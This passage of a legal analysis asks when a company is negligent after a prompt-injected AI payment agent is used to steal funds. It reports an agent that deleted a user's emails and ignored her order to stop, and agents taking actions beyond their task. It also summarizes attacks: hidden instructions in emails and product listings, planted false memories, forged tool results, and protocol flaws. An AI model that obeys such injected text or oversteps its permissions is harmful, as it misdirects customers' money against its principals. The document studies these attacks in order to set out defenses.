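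Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels and linked their computer systems to its own network in Phoenix, Arizona. In April 2008 hackers entered a Phoenix hotel's network and guessed logins until they reached an administrator's account at Wyndham. They obtained unencrypted information from more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to an internet domain in Russia. In March 2009 hackers again got in through an administrator's account and took the card details of about 50,000 customers of 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed only two months later, when customers complained of fraudulent charges, and then found the same kind of malware used in the first attack. Late that year, a third intrusion exposed the cards of about 69,000 customers of 28 hotels, which Wyndham learned from a credit card company in January 2010. The FTC put the total at more than 619,000 consumers and at least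 $10.6 million in fraudulent charges.

According to the FTC, hotels stored card numbers as readable text. At least one hotel's system had "micros", after its developer, as both the user name and the password. Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points between the hotels, its own network and the internet. It knowingly let a hotel connect with an operating system that had received no security update for more than three years. It also lacked an adequate inventory of connected computers, so it could not find the source of at least one attack. The FTC also alleged that Wyndham did not properly restrict outside suppliers' access, look for intruders or follow up on earlier incidents.

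Under 15 U.S.C. § 45(n), a provision that Congress added in 1994, the FTC may treat a practice as unfair only if three conditions hold:

- The practice causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Ambro read this as a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the probability and expected size of the harm at a given level of security against the cost to consumers of stronger security. These factors are close to Hand's P, L and B, except that Hand counted the burden on the owner, while Ambro counted costs that reach consumers, for instance through higher prices. The Hand test also has no separate condition about whether victims could have avoided the harm, although a claimant's own carelessness can still reduce or defeat a negligence claim.

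Whether customers could have avoided the loss would matter for agents. The travel company's customers cannot inspect its agent or set its limits, so they could hardly have avoided the theft. A Robinhood customer who connects an outside agent and switches off approval of each purchase has more control, and a company could argue that the loss was avoidable. That argument is weaker if the company misdescribed its safeguards. Wyndham claimed in its privacy policy that it used "industry standard practices", and the FTC argued that customers who read this had no reason to book elsewhere.

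Ambro found no authority for Wyndham's argument that a business cannot be treating its customers unfairly when criminals have victimized the business itself. A company can be liable for harm that criminals inflict if the crime was foreseeable, and he thought it especially implausible to call the second and third attacks unforeseeable. Wyndham also argued that the FTC's theory would let it sue supermarkets that were sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. Ambro answered that a supermarket should hardly be immune if it left so many peels around that 619,000 customers fell.

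Wyndham's other main argument was that it lacked fair notice because the FTC had never told companies which security measures they needed. Constitutional due process prevents the government from punishing people under rules they could not have known. Wyndham wanted the strict version, which entitles a company to "ascertainable certainty" about what an agency's rules require. Ambro replied that this version applies when judges defer to an agency's interpretation, and Wyndham itself insisted that there was no such interpretation here. Because the court was interpreting the statute itself, notice was fair if Wyndham could foresee that a court could find its conduct unfair. Companies are entitled to relatively little notice under civil statutes that regulate economic activity.

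On the facts alleged, Wyndham had plenty of warning. The FTC alleged that some places had no firewall at all and that some users never had to change a factory-set password. Hackers had broken in three times. In 2007 the FTC had published a guidebook that advised businesses against many of the same practices. It had also filed an earlier complaint against CardSystems Solutions, in which each allegation closely matched one against Wyndham.

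The court expressly left "for another day" whether Wyndham's alleged security practices failed the cost-benefit analysis. The appeal concerned a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before trial, so the judges had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true. Wyndham settled with the FTC later in 2015, and no court decided whether its security was unreasonable. The decision therefore does not establish that a missing firewall is unfair, let alone a missing payment cap. It does suggest that a deployer with no payment limit is in a worse position than one whose limit turned out to be too high, and that a deployer's position becomes much worse after the first theft.

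### Orders to be reasonable

In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), LabMD, a laboratory that tested samples for cancer, defeated the FTC in the Eleventh Circuit. Its billing manager's computer had the file-sharing program LimeWire on it, against company policy, and the program had exposed a file with the personal information of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a security company, downloaded the file and offered LabMD its services. When LabMD refused, Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The FTC eventually ordered LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

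Judge Tjoflat assumed, without deciding, that negligent data security can be an unfair practice. He still set aside the FTC's order because it didn't specify what LabMD had to stop doing or install. He gave the example of the FTC later accusing LabMD of omitting some measure "x". One expert would testify that a reasonable program needs x, an equally qualified expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would help a judge choose between them. Yet LabMD could have faced a penalty of up to $41,484 for each violation, or for each day of a continuing violation.

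The two decisions are compatible because they concern different stages of a case. *Wyndham* allows the FTC to judge a company's past conduct by a broad standard of reasonableness, but under *LabMD* the FTC cannot turn that standard into an order enforceable by fines. Under Tjoflat's reasoning, an order to "keep the agent reasonably secure" would be unenforceable, but an order to cap the agent's payments to new payees at $5,000 a day would be specific enough to enforce.

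Customers who sue for negligence do not face this problem, because they want compensation, not an order about the company's future conduct. A jury can find that the company was careless on a particular day without designing a security program. But the customers must also prove duty, causation and damage, whereas the FTC can act against a practice that is only likely to injure consumers.

FTC cases help private claimants mainly as evidence of what careful companies do and what a company should have known. Tjoflat traced the FTC's standard of reasonable security to the common law of negligence, so the two overlap. The FTC has since acted against Illusory, the developer of the Nomad Bridge, over its security. Banks face another test, which requires their security procedures for payment orders to be "commercially reasonable".

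### Official guidance as evidence

No court has yet ruled on what reasonable security for a payment agent requires, so both sides in a lawsuit would turn to published guidance. The most directly relevant is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) dates the guidance to 1 May and describes it as the first from these five countries specifically on AI agents.

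The agencies recommend never giving an agent "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. One of their scenarios resembles the travel company's situation. An organization lets an agent handle procurement and communicate with vendors, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. A criminal takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. The agencies also mention that malicious instructions in emails can manipulate agents.

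A claimant could use the joint cyber agency guidance to prove that the danger was publicly known and that practical precautions existed. In its summary, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends strict control of agents' privileges, continuous monitoring, human oversight and gradual deployment. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* adds that the agencies want people to approve high-impact actions, which would surely include a transfer of the company's whole balance but probably not a $100 hotel bill.

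In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes too early and had removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by pointing to the risks its guidance had described. The incident did not involve theft, but each such reminder makes it harder for a deployer to claim that it did not know about the risks.

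Three things limit the document's weight in court. It is advice and not law, although Ambro relied on the FTC's guidebook, which was also advice, as a source of warning. It also cannot show what a company should have known before May 2026. Finally, parts of it demand more than the Hand test would. The agencies advise organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which, taken literally, would rule out an agent that controls $1 million. A company that followed this advice would lose the agent's whole benefit, a far greater burden than a $15,000 cap. A court would more likely ask whether the company had limited the agent's powers than whether it should have used an agent at all.

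American technical standards are less advanced. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary standards that companies and courts often consult. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reports that in August 2025 NIST was planning sets of security controls for several kinds of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that a NIST manager expected a cybersecurity profile for AI in summer 2026, subject to approval. NIST also invited public comments in March and April 2026 as part of another initiative, on standards for agents, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

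On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks on AI agents and ways to reduce the damage, with comments open until 18 December. Hamin (2026) explains in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the draft classifies attacks and defines terms so that later standards and practice guides can use the same language. A claimant can use the draft to show that experts recognized a type of attack, but it does not list the controls that a careful deployer must have.

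The same is true of the top-ten list for agentic applications from OWASP, a nonprofit organization that catalogs common weaknesses in software. Such a list can alert a deployer to a risk, but it cannot settle how much a company with a given balance should spend on reducing it. The joint guidance acknowledges "the immaturity of relevant standards". A deployer could cite that remark to explain why it had no recognized checklist to follow, but it would be a poor excuse for omitting a spending limit, because spending limits long predate AI agents.

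Even a mature standard would not decide a case alone. In a 2013 case against Carthage College, the Seventh Circuit repeated that formal industry standards do not decide a negligence claim on their own. Complying with a standard helps the company and departing from it helps the claimant, but neither guarantees the outcome.

Detailed standards could also burden some companies more than others. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a review of comments sent to NIST, points out that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. The Hand test partly allows for this. If the travel company held only $100,000, a $15,000 cap would save it $3,600 a year at the same 4% risk, and it could reasonably do without one. But if its card issuer offers a spending limit at no extra charge, even a very small company has no good reason to leave it off.

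## What a company should have known about prompt injection

The Hand test counts only foreseeable risks, meaning those a reasonable company would have recognized when it chose its precautions. A travel company that has never heard of prompt injection can still be at fault if a reasonable company in its position would have found out about it before letting an agent spend $1 million. To avoid hindsight, a judge has to ask what the company could have known the day before the theft.

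Foreseeability affects duty, breach and causation in a negligence claim. The Georgia Court of Appeals relied on it to find that a urology practice owed its patients a duty. When a court considers breach, foreseeability determines which dangers count towards the probability P. It also limits causation, because a careless company is usually not liable for a kind of harm that nobody would have expected from its carelessness.

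### How much detail the company had to foresee

The travel company's customers would argue that some hidden instruction was bound to deceive an agent that reads strangers' emails. The company would reply that nobody could have predicted that this hotel would send an email with this wording. Whether the theft was foreseeable depends on how specifically the court describes the attack.

Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it came about was not. If a company had to foresee an attack's exact wording, it would never be liable for a new attack, since thieves can always rephrase. If it only had to foresee that criminals steal, the requirement would exclude nothing. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a defendant can be liable even if it could not have foreseen the manner or the extent of the harm. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963),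 workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while two boys were playing there, and the explosion badly burned one of them. The House of Lords allowed the boy's claim because burns from the lamps were foreseeable, even though nobody had expected an explosion.

How specifically the company must have foreseen the attack also depends on which precaution the claimant says was missing. A cap on payments to new payees limits the loss from a hidden instruction, a stolen password or a simple mistake by the model, so a company can see the need for one without foreseeing a particular attack. A filter for white text in emails works against only one trick, and omitting it is not careless until careful companies know about that trick. Customers who complain about a missing cap therefore need to prove only that some injection was likely to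 succeed, while those who complain about a missing filter must prove that the company should have expected that type of injection.

### Attacks on agents that handle money

Researchers had described indirect prompt injection by 2023. In August 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Schneier gave no failure rates, so a deployer could not estimate from his warning how often its own agent would fail. But a company that started using a payment agent after that date could not reasonably claim that the general danger was unknown.

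*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) was an early demonstration that prompt injection could make a crypto agent send real money. The researchers studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework whose agents together managed more than $25 million. They gave an agent a wallet and an account on the social network X, then replied to it there with a request for a transfer. The agent sent them 0.001 ether, first on a test network and then from a wallet with real funds. The researchers stopped this attack with a simple defense, which marked all outside text as untrusted data and told the model not to follow instructions in it.

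The same defense failed when the researchers attacked the agent's memory. ElizaOS kept conversations from all users and platforms in one database and showed the model parts of it before each decision. Through a chat on Discord, the researchers planted a false record of earlier conversations. When a user on X later asked the agent to transfer some tokens, it sent them to the researchers' address. The user's request was genuine, so checking it for hidden instructions would have found nothing.

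Patlan and colleagues tested both methods on four models with a benchmark of more than 150 blockchain tasks and 500 attacks. An attack succeeded if it made the agent do what the attacker wanted. Against the strongest model, ordinary injections almost never worked, but false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. Extra training helped much more than written warnings did. Training a smaller model on examples of such attacks cut the success rate of false memories on simple tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%.

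Those models and rates are now out of date, but the study is still useful as a warning about one route of attack. A crypto trading service that lets strangers write to its agent's memory would struggle to call a false-memory attack unforeseeable after 2025, because a company in that business should follow research on the tools it uses. A court would expect less of a travel company, although even that company could understand why it needs a payment cap without knowing anything about agent memory.

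### Google's payment protocol

Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) to make agents' purchases verifiable. The user signs three digital records called mandates, which cover what the user wants, the finished shopping cart and the payment. Nobody can alter a signed mandate without detection. But a model helps decide what goes into the mandate, and an attacker can influence the model before the user signs.

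*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) tested this weak point in January 2026 with a shopping system of four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In every trial, the system had to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. In ten trials without an attack, no irrelevant product came first. In ten more, a malicious seller hid instructions in a product description, and the seller's product came first every time, six times in a ranking that clearly contradicted what the shopper wanted. In the last ten, a malicious user tried to talk the system into revealing another customer's data and succeeded twice. None of the attacks broke the system's cryptographic protections.

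With only ten trials, two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The study also did not divert any payment, and in the version of AP2 that it tested, the shopper still had to approve the cart. An agent with payment authority would have no such check. The evidence is limited, but it gives deployers a useful warning that a validly signed order may still be the result of an attack, because the signature proves only that nobody changed the order after it was signed.

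### Flaws that do not depend on the model

In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) looked for weaknesses in the software around the model. He calls an attack structural if it can succeed whichever model the agent uses, and semantic if success depends on the model. Prompt injection is semantic because the model has to follow the attacker's text. In July 2026 he reported 33 structural flaws: 14 in AP2; 11 in CoralOS, a server that coordinates groups of agents; and 8 in Fetch.ai's uAgents, a toolkit for building agents that find each other through a central registry.

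Louck combined three of the CoralOS flaws into one attack. CoralOS accepted descriptions of agents from an online marketplace without checking who had written them, so a false description could carry hidden instructions to the model. It also wrote the secret key for each agent's session to its logs, where Louck found one within 138 milliseconds. Anyone who could read the logs could take over the session. When CoralOS requested the wallet address of an agent it was hiring from another server, it accepted the address without verifying whose wallet it was. A thief who controlled that server could therefore supply his own address without having to deceive a model.

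The 33 findings vary in kind and in the evidence behind them. One of the 11 CoralOS findings is the combined attack itself. Louck demonstrated most of the CoralOS flaws on a running system, but established 13 of the 14 AP2 flaws only by analyzing Google's sample code, which a company may change before using it. Google declined his AP2 reports under its reward program for security flaws in open-source software. None of the tests moved real money.

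A deployer could not easily have known about a particular error in CoralOS before Louck published his study on 27 July 2026. After that, a company that used CoralOS to make payments had good reason to check its version, especially as Louck planned to release his attack code on 4 October. But the general mistake, sending money to a new account number without verifying it, is much older than AI agents. Any company that pays suppliers should know that it must verify the number first.

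Louck also measured how often models obeyed the false marketplace description. He tested eight models from five companies, each 180 times, with three versions of the hidden instruction. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the attacker's wallet every time, and Mistral Large chose it 99% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 68% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 10% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the small, older Claude 3 Haiku never chose it. Louck attributes the difference to alignment training, which teaches a model how to behave, though eight models are too few to establish the cause.

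For a negligence claim, the differences between models matter more than what causes them. Two companies could have used the same agent software and tools with different models, and one would have lost the money every time while the other lost nothing. The 1,440 trials cost Louck a total of 72 cents in model fees. A deployer would also have to pay someone to design such a test, but comparing a few models before entrusting one with $1 million is a cheap precaution.

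### Success rates of newer models

Model developers publish test results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark for indirect prompt injection. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, is the same model with additional safeguards against misuse.

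Models' resistance to prompt injection improved quickly in 2026. Gray Swan, a security company, worked with the UK AI Security Institute to attack models in 19 scenarios. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the results, a single attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.1% of the time against the later Claude Mythos Preview. Even with 100 attempts, the rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

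The success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Extra safeguards lowered that last figure only to 57.1%.

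In a later coding test of other Claude models, a few attacks succeeded. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, reports from Anthropic's system card that attacks that adapt to the model's responses succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8. The testers made 200 attempts in each scenario. OpenAI's results also varied with the setting. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attacked directly through the chat, but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content.

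The travel company's agent reads outside content, including suppliers' invoices and web pages. The company therefore could not reasonably rely on a low rate of successful prompt injection in chat or coding to estimate its risk from that content. It would need results from a similar task or from its own test.

### Why a low rate is not a low risk

A thief can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

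1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Under the Hand test, the travel company's $15,000 cap saves more than it costs if the yearly chance of losing the whole balance is above about 1.5%. The last column below gives the number of attempts a year that would produce that chance, assuming every successful injection empties the account.

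| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts | At least one success in 1,000 attempts | Attempts a year that justify the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | More than 99.9% | 2 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 16 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 153 |

Even if only 0.1% of attacks succeed, a company that receives one a day has a 31% chance of at least one success in a year. Many successful injections would take less than the whole balance, and other checks might stop some of them, so it would take more than 16 attempts to justify the cap. But the company's email address is public, and emails cost a thief almost nothing to send.

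Some risk remains even when the measured success rate is zero. Louck calculates that no successes in 180 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 2%. At that rate, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed. His trials also used only three versions of the attack, and a thief could use a different one.

The formula is wrong when attempts are not independent, as the results for Opus 4.6 illustrate. If each attempt through the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, probably because attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios and nearly always failed in others. For a company whose agent is hard to attack, the formula overstates the danger, and a thief gains little by resending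 an email that has already failed.

The danger can also be greater than the formula suggests, because a thief can pay for access to the same model, practice in private and send the company only an attack that has already worked. The company then sees a single attempt with a high chance of success. The same attack may also work against other companies that use the model. A success rate measured with fixed attacks underestimates this risk, so results from adaptive attacks are better evidence of what a deployer should expect.

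### The argument that no defense is complete

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The same month, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it may never be possible to eliminate prompt injection the way programmers can eliminate SQL injection, an older attack that smuggles commands into a database. Programmers can make a database treat certain text only as data, but they have no equally reliable way to make a language model do the same.

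A deployer could cite these statements in its defense. It would argue that no available measure stops every injection and that the law does not demand the impossible, so a successful injection does not show that the deployer was careless.

The technical premise is true on present evidence. Newer models resist far more attacks than older ones, but neither a very low success rate nor a run of failed attacks proves that the next attack will fail. The legal premise is also true, since under the Hand test a company is negligent only if it omitted a precaution that was worth its cost.

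A precaution against prompt injection can be worth its cost even if it doesn't stop every attack. No sprinkler system puts out every fire, but the owner of a warehouse full of other people's goods may still be careless not to install one. After Patlan and colleagues' extra training, 1.7% of the attacks still succeeded, but the training stopped most of the others. A deployer in Louck's test could have avoided every loss by choosing another model. A payment cap reduces the loss when an injection succeeds, though it doesn't make the model any harder to deceive.

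A deployer cannot excuse a structural flaw by arguing that language models are hard to secure. A system that accepts a payee's wallet address without verification has an ordinary software error with a known remedy. CoralOS's developers had already fixed another error Louck found, which could let simultaneous requests exceed a budget.

However, the argument prevents the customers from relying on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). Under this doctrine, a jury may infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it, such as a barrel falling from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. Injections can succeed against careful companies too, so the customers will probably have to identify a precaution that the deployer should have taken. A deployer that chose a resistant model, capped the agent's payments and still lost $5,000 to a new kind of injection would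 have a good defense.

### The argument that unlimited authority is itself careless

The customers might argue instead that everyone knew attackers could deceive these models, so giving a model unlimited authority to make payments was careless, whatever other precautions the company took.

The premise that prompt injection was publicly known is strong for any theft after the summer of 2025. It is stronger still after May 2026, when cyber security agencies from five countries warned that malicious instructions in emails can manipulate agents. Some deployers may still not have known. A travel company, for example, would not normally read the 319-page system card for Fable 5. But a reasonable company would ask some questions before letting new software control $1 million of its customers' money, and a basic search would turn up the official warnings. A small business could more plausibly say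 that it had relied on a seller's assurance that the agent was safe.

The argument also assumes that a company which knows about a danger must limit it. Under the Hand test, whether it must do so depends partly on the cost of limiting the danger. A company with a small balance could reasonably do without an expensive cap, but if $1 million is at stake and a cap costs $15,000 a year, the customers' case is much stronger than the company's.

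A deployer that argues no defense is complete strengthens the case against it, because it admits that it expected some injections to succeed. That expectation is the best reason to limit how much an attacker can take with each one.

The deployer's better reply would be that its model had become so robust that a theft was too unlikely to justify the cap. If 0.01% of injection attempts succeeded, for example, this would hold only if the deployer expected fewer than 153 attempts a year. To support this reply, it would need results from testing the model it used on material like the emails its agent read, and some record of how often attackers had tried. A general claim that the model had passed its provider's tests would not be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that finding no failures in tests of whether the model behaves as intended does not establish that it is reliable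 across settings. The same caution applies to an agent that passed an injection test on coding tasks but is now used to pay hotel bills.

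## Safeguards that do not rely on the model

A deployer can limit its losses without knowing how often its model will fail. The travel company could build a limit into its payment tool of $5,000 a day to new payees. The tool would add up these payments and refuse any that took the day's total over $5,000, even if the thief's email had deceived the model. If the company only wrote the limit in the agent's instructions, a deceived model could ignore it.

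A limit that exists only as an instruction to the agent can fail. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

A limit works only if the agent cannot edit or bypass it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) therefore recommends placing spending caps and lists of approved counterparties as close to the wallet as possible. Deployers often have to add such limits themselves. None of the three commerce platforms that Louck studied restricts payment destinations by default. He built a gateway outside the platforms that stopped four of his five classes of structural flaw without changing the platforms' code.

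### Allowlists of payees

An allowlist is a fixed list of permitted payees or actions, and the system refuses all others. An employee of the travel company enters each hotel's account number on the list. When the agent requests a payment, the tool ignores the name on the invoice and pays only if the account number is listed. The email with the white text would fail because the thief's account is not on the list.

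*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured the effect of a program that checks every transfer. In a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into making forbidden payments. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models, with and without the check. Where the rules allowed only certain recipients, the models alone paid a forbidden one in 140 of 76,842 runs. With the check, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and 25,370 of those runs still included a payment to an approved recipient.

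Of the 140 forbidden payments, 112 happened because the attacker's message contained a forged result from the tool that verifies payees, which led the model to treat the recipient as already approved. The forgery did not affect the external program, which looked up the recipient again.

Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient, but this result depends heavily on who happened to take part, since two of the 790 contest sessions produced half of the forbidden payments. It is therefore weak evidence that a deployer could choose a good model and skip the check. Uchibeke's company promotes this kind of check, and he did not test how often it would refuse legitimate payments.

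An allowlist does not stop theft through an approved payee. A dishonest hotel, or a criminal who has hacked its billing system, can send an inflated invoice payable to the usual account. A criminal can also join the list as a real supplier and later bill for bookings that nobody made. To catch these thefts, the tool has to compare each invoice with the booking and the agreed price in the company's own records.

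The main drawback is delay and upkeep, because a new hotel cannot receive money until an employee has added it to the list of approved payees. This is a minor nuisance for a company with regular suppliers but a serious problem for an agent that must pay strangers.

### Caps per payment and per day

A cap on each payment would stop a single transfer of $1 million but not 200 transfers of $5,000, so the system also needs a cap on the total. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agent payments, tracks rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals, including pending payments. If several of its policies apply to an agent, the most permissive one takes precedence, so one careless exception can override a strict cap.

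Pending payments matter because two requests can arrive almost together, and both can pass if the system checks both before it records either. When Louck ran two copies of a payment program side by side, they made the same payment twice in 30% to 57% of trials, depending on the gap between checking and recording. With exact timing, they did so every time. Reserving the money in the same step as the check prevents this.

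Caps do not stop small thefts, and a tight cap blocks legitimate work. In the *APEX* (2026) experiments, budget limits outside the model cut spending by 27.3%, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the system refused those that would exceed the budget. The travel company's cap would interfere much less, since it applies only to new payees.

### Separate accounts with small balances

The travel company pays out about $24,000 each working day, so its agent does not need access to $1 million. The company can keep most of the money in an account the agent has no login for and move $25,000 into the agent's account each morning. A thief who takes complete control of the agent then gets at most $25,000 that day.

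This safeguard works even if the company's own software has a flaw like the one Louck found, because the agent cannot spend money that is not in its account. It fails if the account refills automatically, because a thief who went unnoticed for four days could take $100,000. An employee should therefore compare the day's payments with the bookings before adding more money. This takes some staff time, and on a busy day a hotel may have to wait until the next morning for payment.

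### Delays and recall windows

A delay gives people a chance to notice a theft before the money leaves. The payment tool holds the agent's requested payment for 24 hours and notifies an employee, who can cancel it. If nobody does, the tool sends the money. The company may be able to recall a card payment or bank transfer afterwards, but it has to stop a crypto transfer before it is sent.

A delay achieves nothing if nobody reads the notices or if the false invoice looks ordinary. It costs little money, but it can make the agent useless for urgent payments, such as a deposit on a room for tonight. A company can reduce this problem by delaying only payments to new payees and payments that a fraud-screening program flags.

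Payment screening alone is a weak defense against prompt injection. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) tested a program that approves, rejects or holds each payment for review. On simulated data, the program caught every payment outside the agent's permitted scope and 99.73% of cases in which an impostor posed as the agent. But it caught only 72.27% of cases in which a thief had manipulated or taken over a genuine agent, a category that includes prompt injection.

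Escrow delays payment until someone has checked the goods. Mao and colleagues describe a protocol for trade between agents in which payments and deliverables stay in escrow while an evaluator agent decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. This protects a buyer from an unknown seller who delivers nothing, unless the seller also controls the evaluator.

### Confirming new payees by another channel

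An allowlist protects funds only if the procedure for changing it is secure. If an email says that a hotel has a new account, an employee should phone the hotel on a number from the original contract, ask for the account number and compare it with the one in the email. If they match, the employee should add the account to the list from a login that the agent cannot use. *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk*, advice to businesses from the law firm Shumaker, likewise recommends verifying identity through trusted company records and never through an email signature or a claimed title.

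The call stops both the white-text email and a message sent from a hacked mailbox, because the thief controls the email but not the phone. It can fail if the thief supplied the phone number at the start, as a fake hotel would, or has an accomplice at the hotel. If the travel company adds 30 payees a month and each call takes ten minutes of staff time at $40 an hour, the calls cost $200 a month.

### Human approval above a threshold

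An approval threshold lets the agent make small payments by itself but holds larger ones until a person approves them. *Provable Authority* (2026) gives an example in which an invented company's agent has limits of $5,000 and $25,000, with a second approver required for payments above $25,000. The system also verifies the payee's details, and approval of one payment does not raise the agent's limit for the next.

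Human approval is already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counted 15 production systems that pause to ask a person for approval. But people approve many requests they should refuse. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. When shown an ordinary prompt, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests.

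The best display that Hossain and colleagues tested quoted the user's original restriction, named the exact action and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps in one sentence. It cut unsafe approvals to 24%, but the typical decision took 33 seconds, up from 16, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. A plain log with the same facts did nearly as well, at 33% unsafe approvals, and the difference could be due to chance.

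These results weaken the case for having an employee check all of the travel company's payments. The earlier estimate that checking would just break even without a cap assumed that the employee caught every fraud. An employee who performed like the volunteers would miss between a quarter and just over half of the frauds. Trained accounts staff might do better, but they would face 240 payments a day instead of 12.

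People who face too many approval requests begin to approve them without reading, a problem called approval fatigue, and some stop reviewing altogether. In 80 of the 290 user reports about agents and files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), people let the agent act without prompts. Some of them would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Letting people set rules in advance does not necessarily prevent an agent from overreaching. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its task. People who were prompted about every action let through about 40% of the overreaching ones. Those who had set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data let through about 60%. They had mostly chosen "ask" over "allow" or "never", and then said yes when prompted.

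An approval threshold can reduce fatigue by leaving only a few requests to review, but a thief can keep each payment below it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) shows that a threshold needs a limit on the total as well, and notes that European payment rules tie an approval to the exact payee and amount. The approval screen should take the payee and amount from the payment order itself, because a deceived agent may describe a theft as an ordinary hotel bill. Shumaker warns that a company that claims in court to have had human oversight may have only a vague approval box and a routine click as evidence.

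### Keeping untrusted text from choosing the payee

The travel company's agent has to read invoices, but their contents need not determine where the money goes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL, a research system that divides the work between two models. A planning model receives only the trusted request, such as "pay this week's hotel bills", and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the invoices and returns values such as a booking number and an amount.

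Ordinary software then runs the program and tracks the source of each value. It can take the hotel's account number from the company's supplier records and refuse any payment whose account number came from an invoice. The white text may still deceive the second model, but that model cannot send money or change the plan. The model can still return an inflated amount, so the company also needs a cap or a comparison with the booking.

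Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, report the newest measurements, from November 2026. Their system turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, including the source from which the payee must come, and checks each tool call against it. They compared it with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. With the model Qwen3-max, the results were:

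| Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 21.2% | 66.3% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 43.1% |
| ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% |

ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, and CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. In another test, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% of the time without its checks on where values come from.

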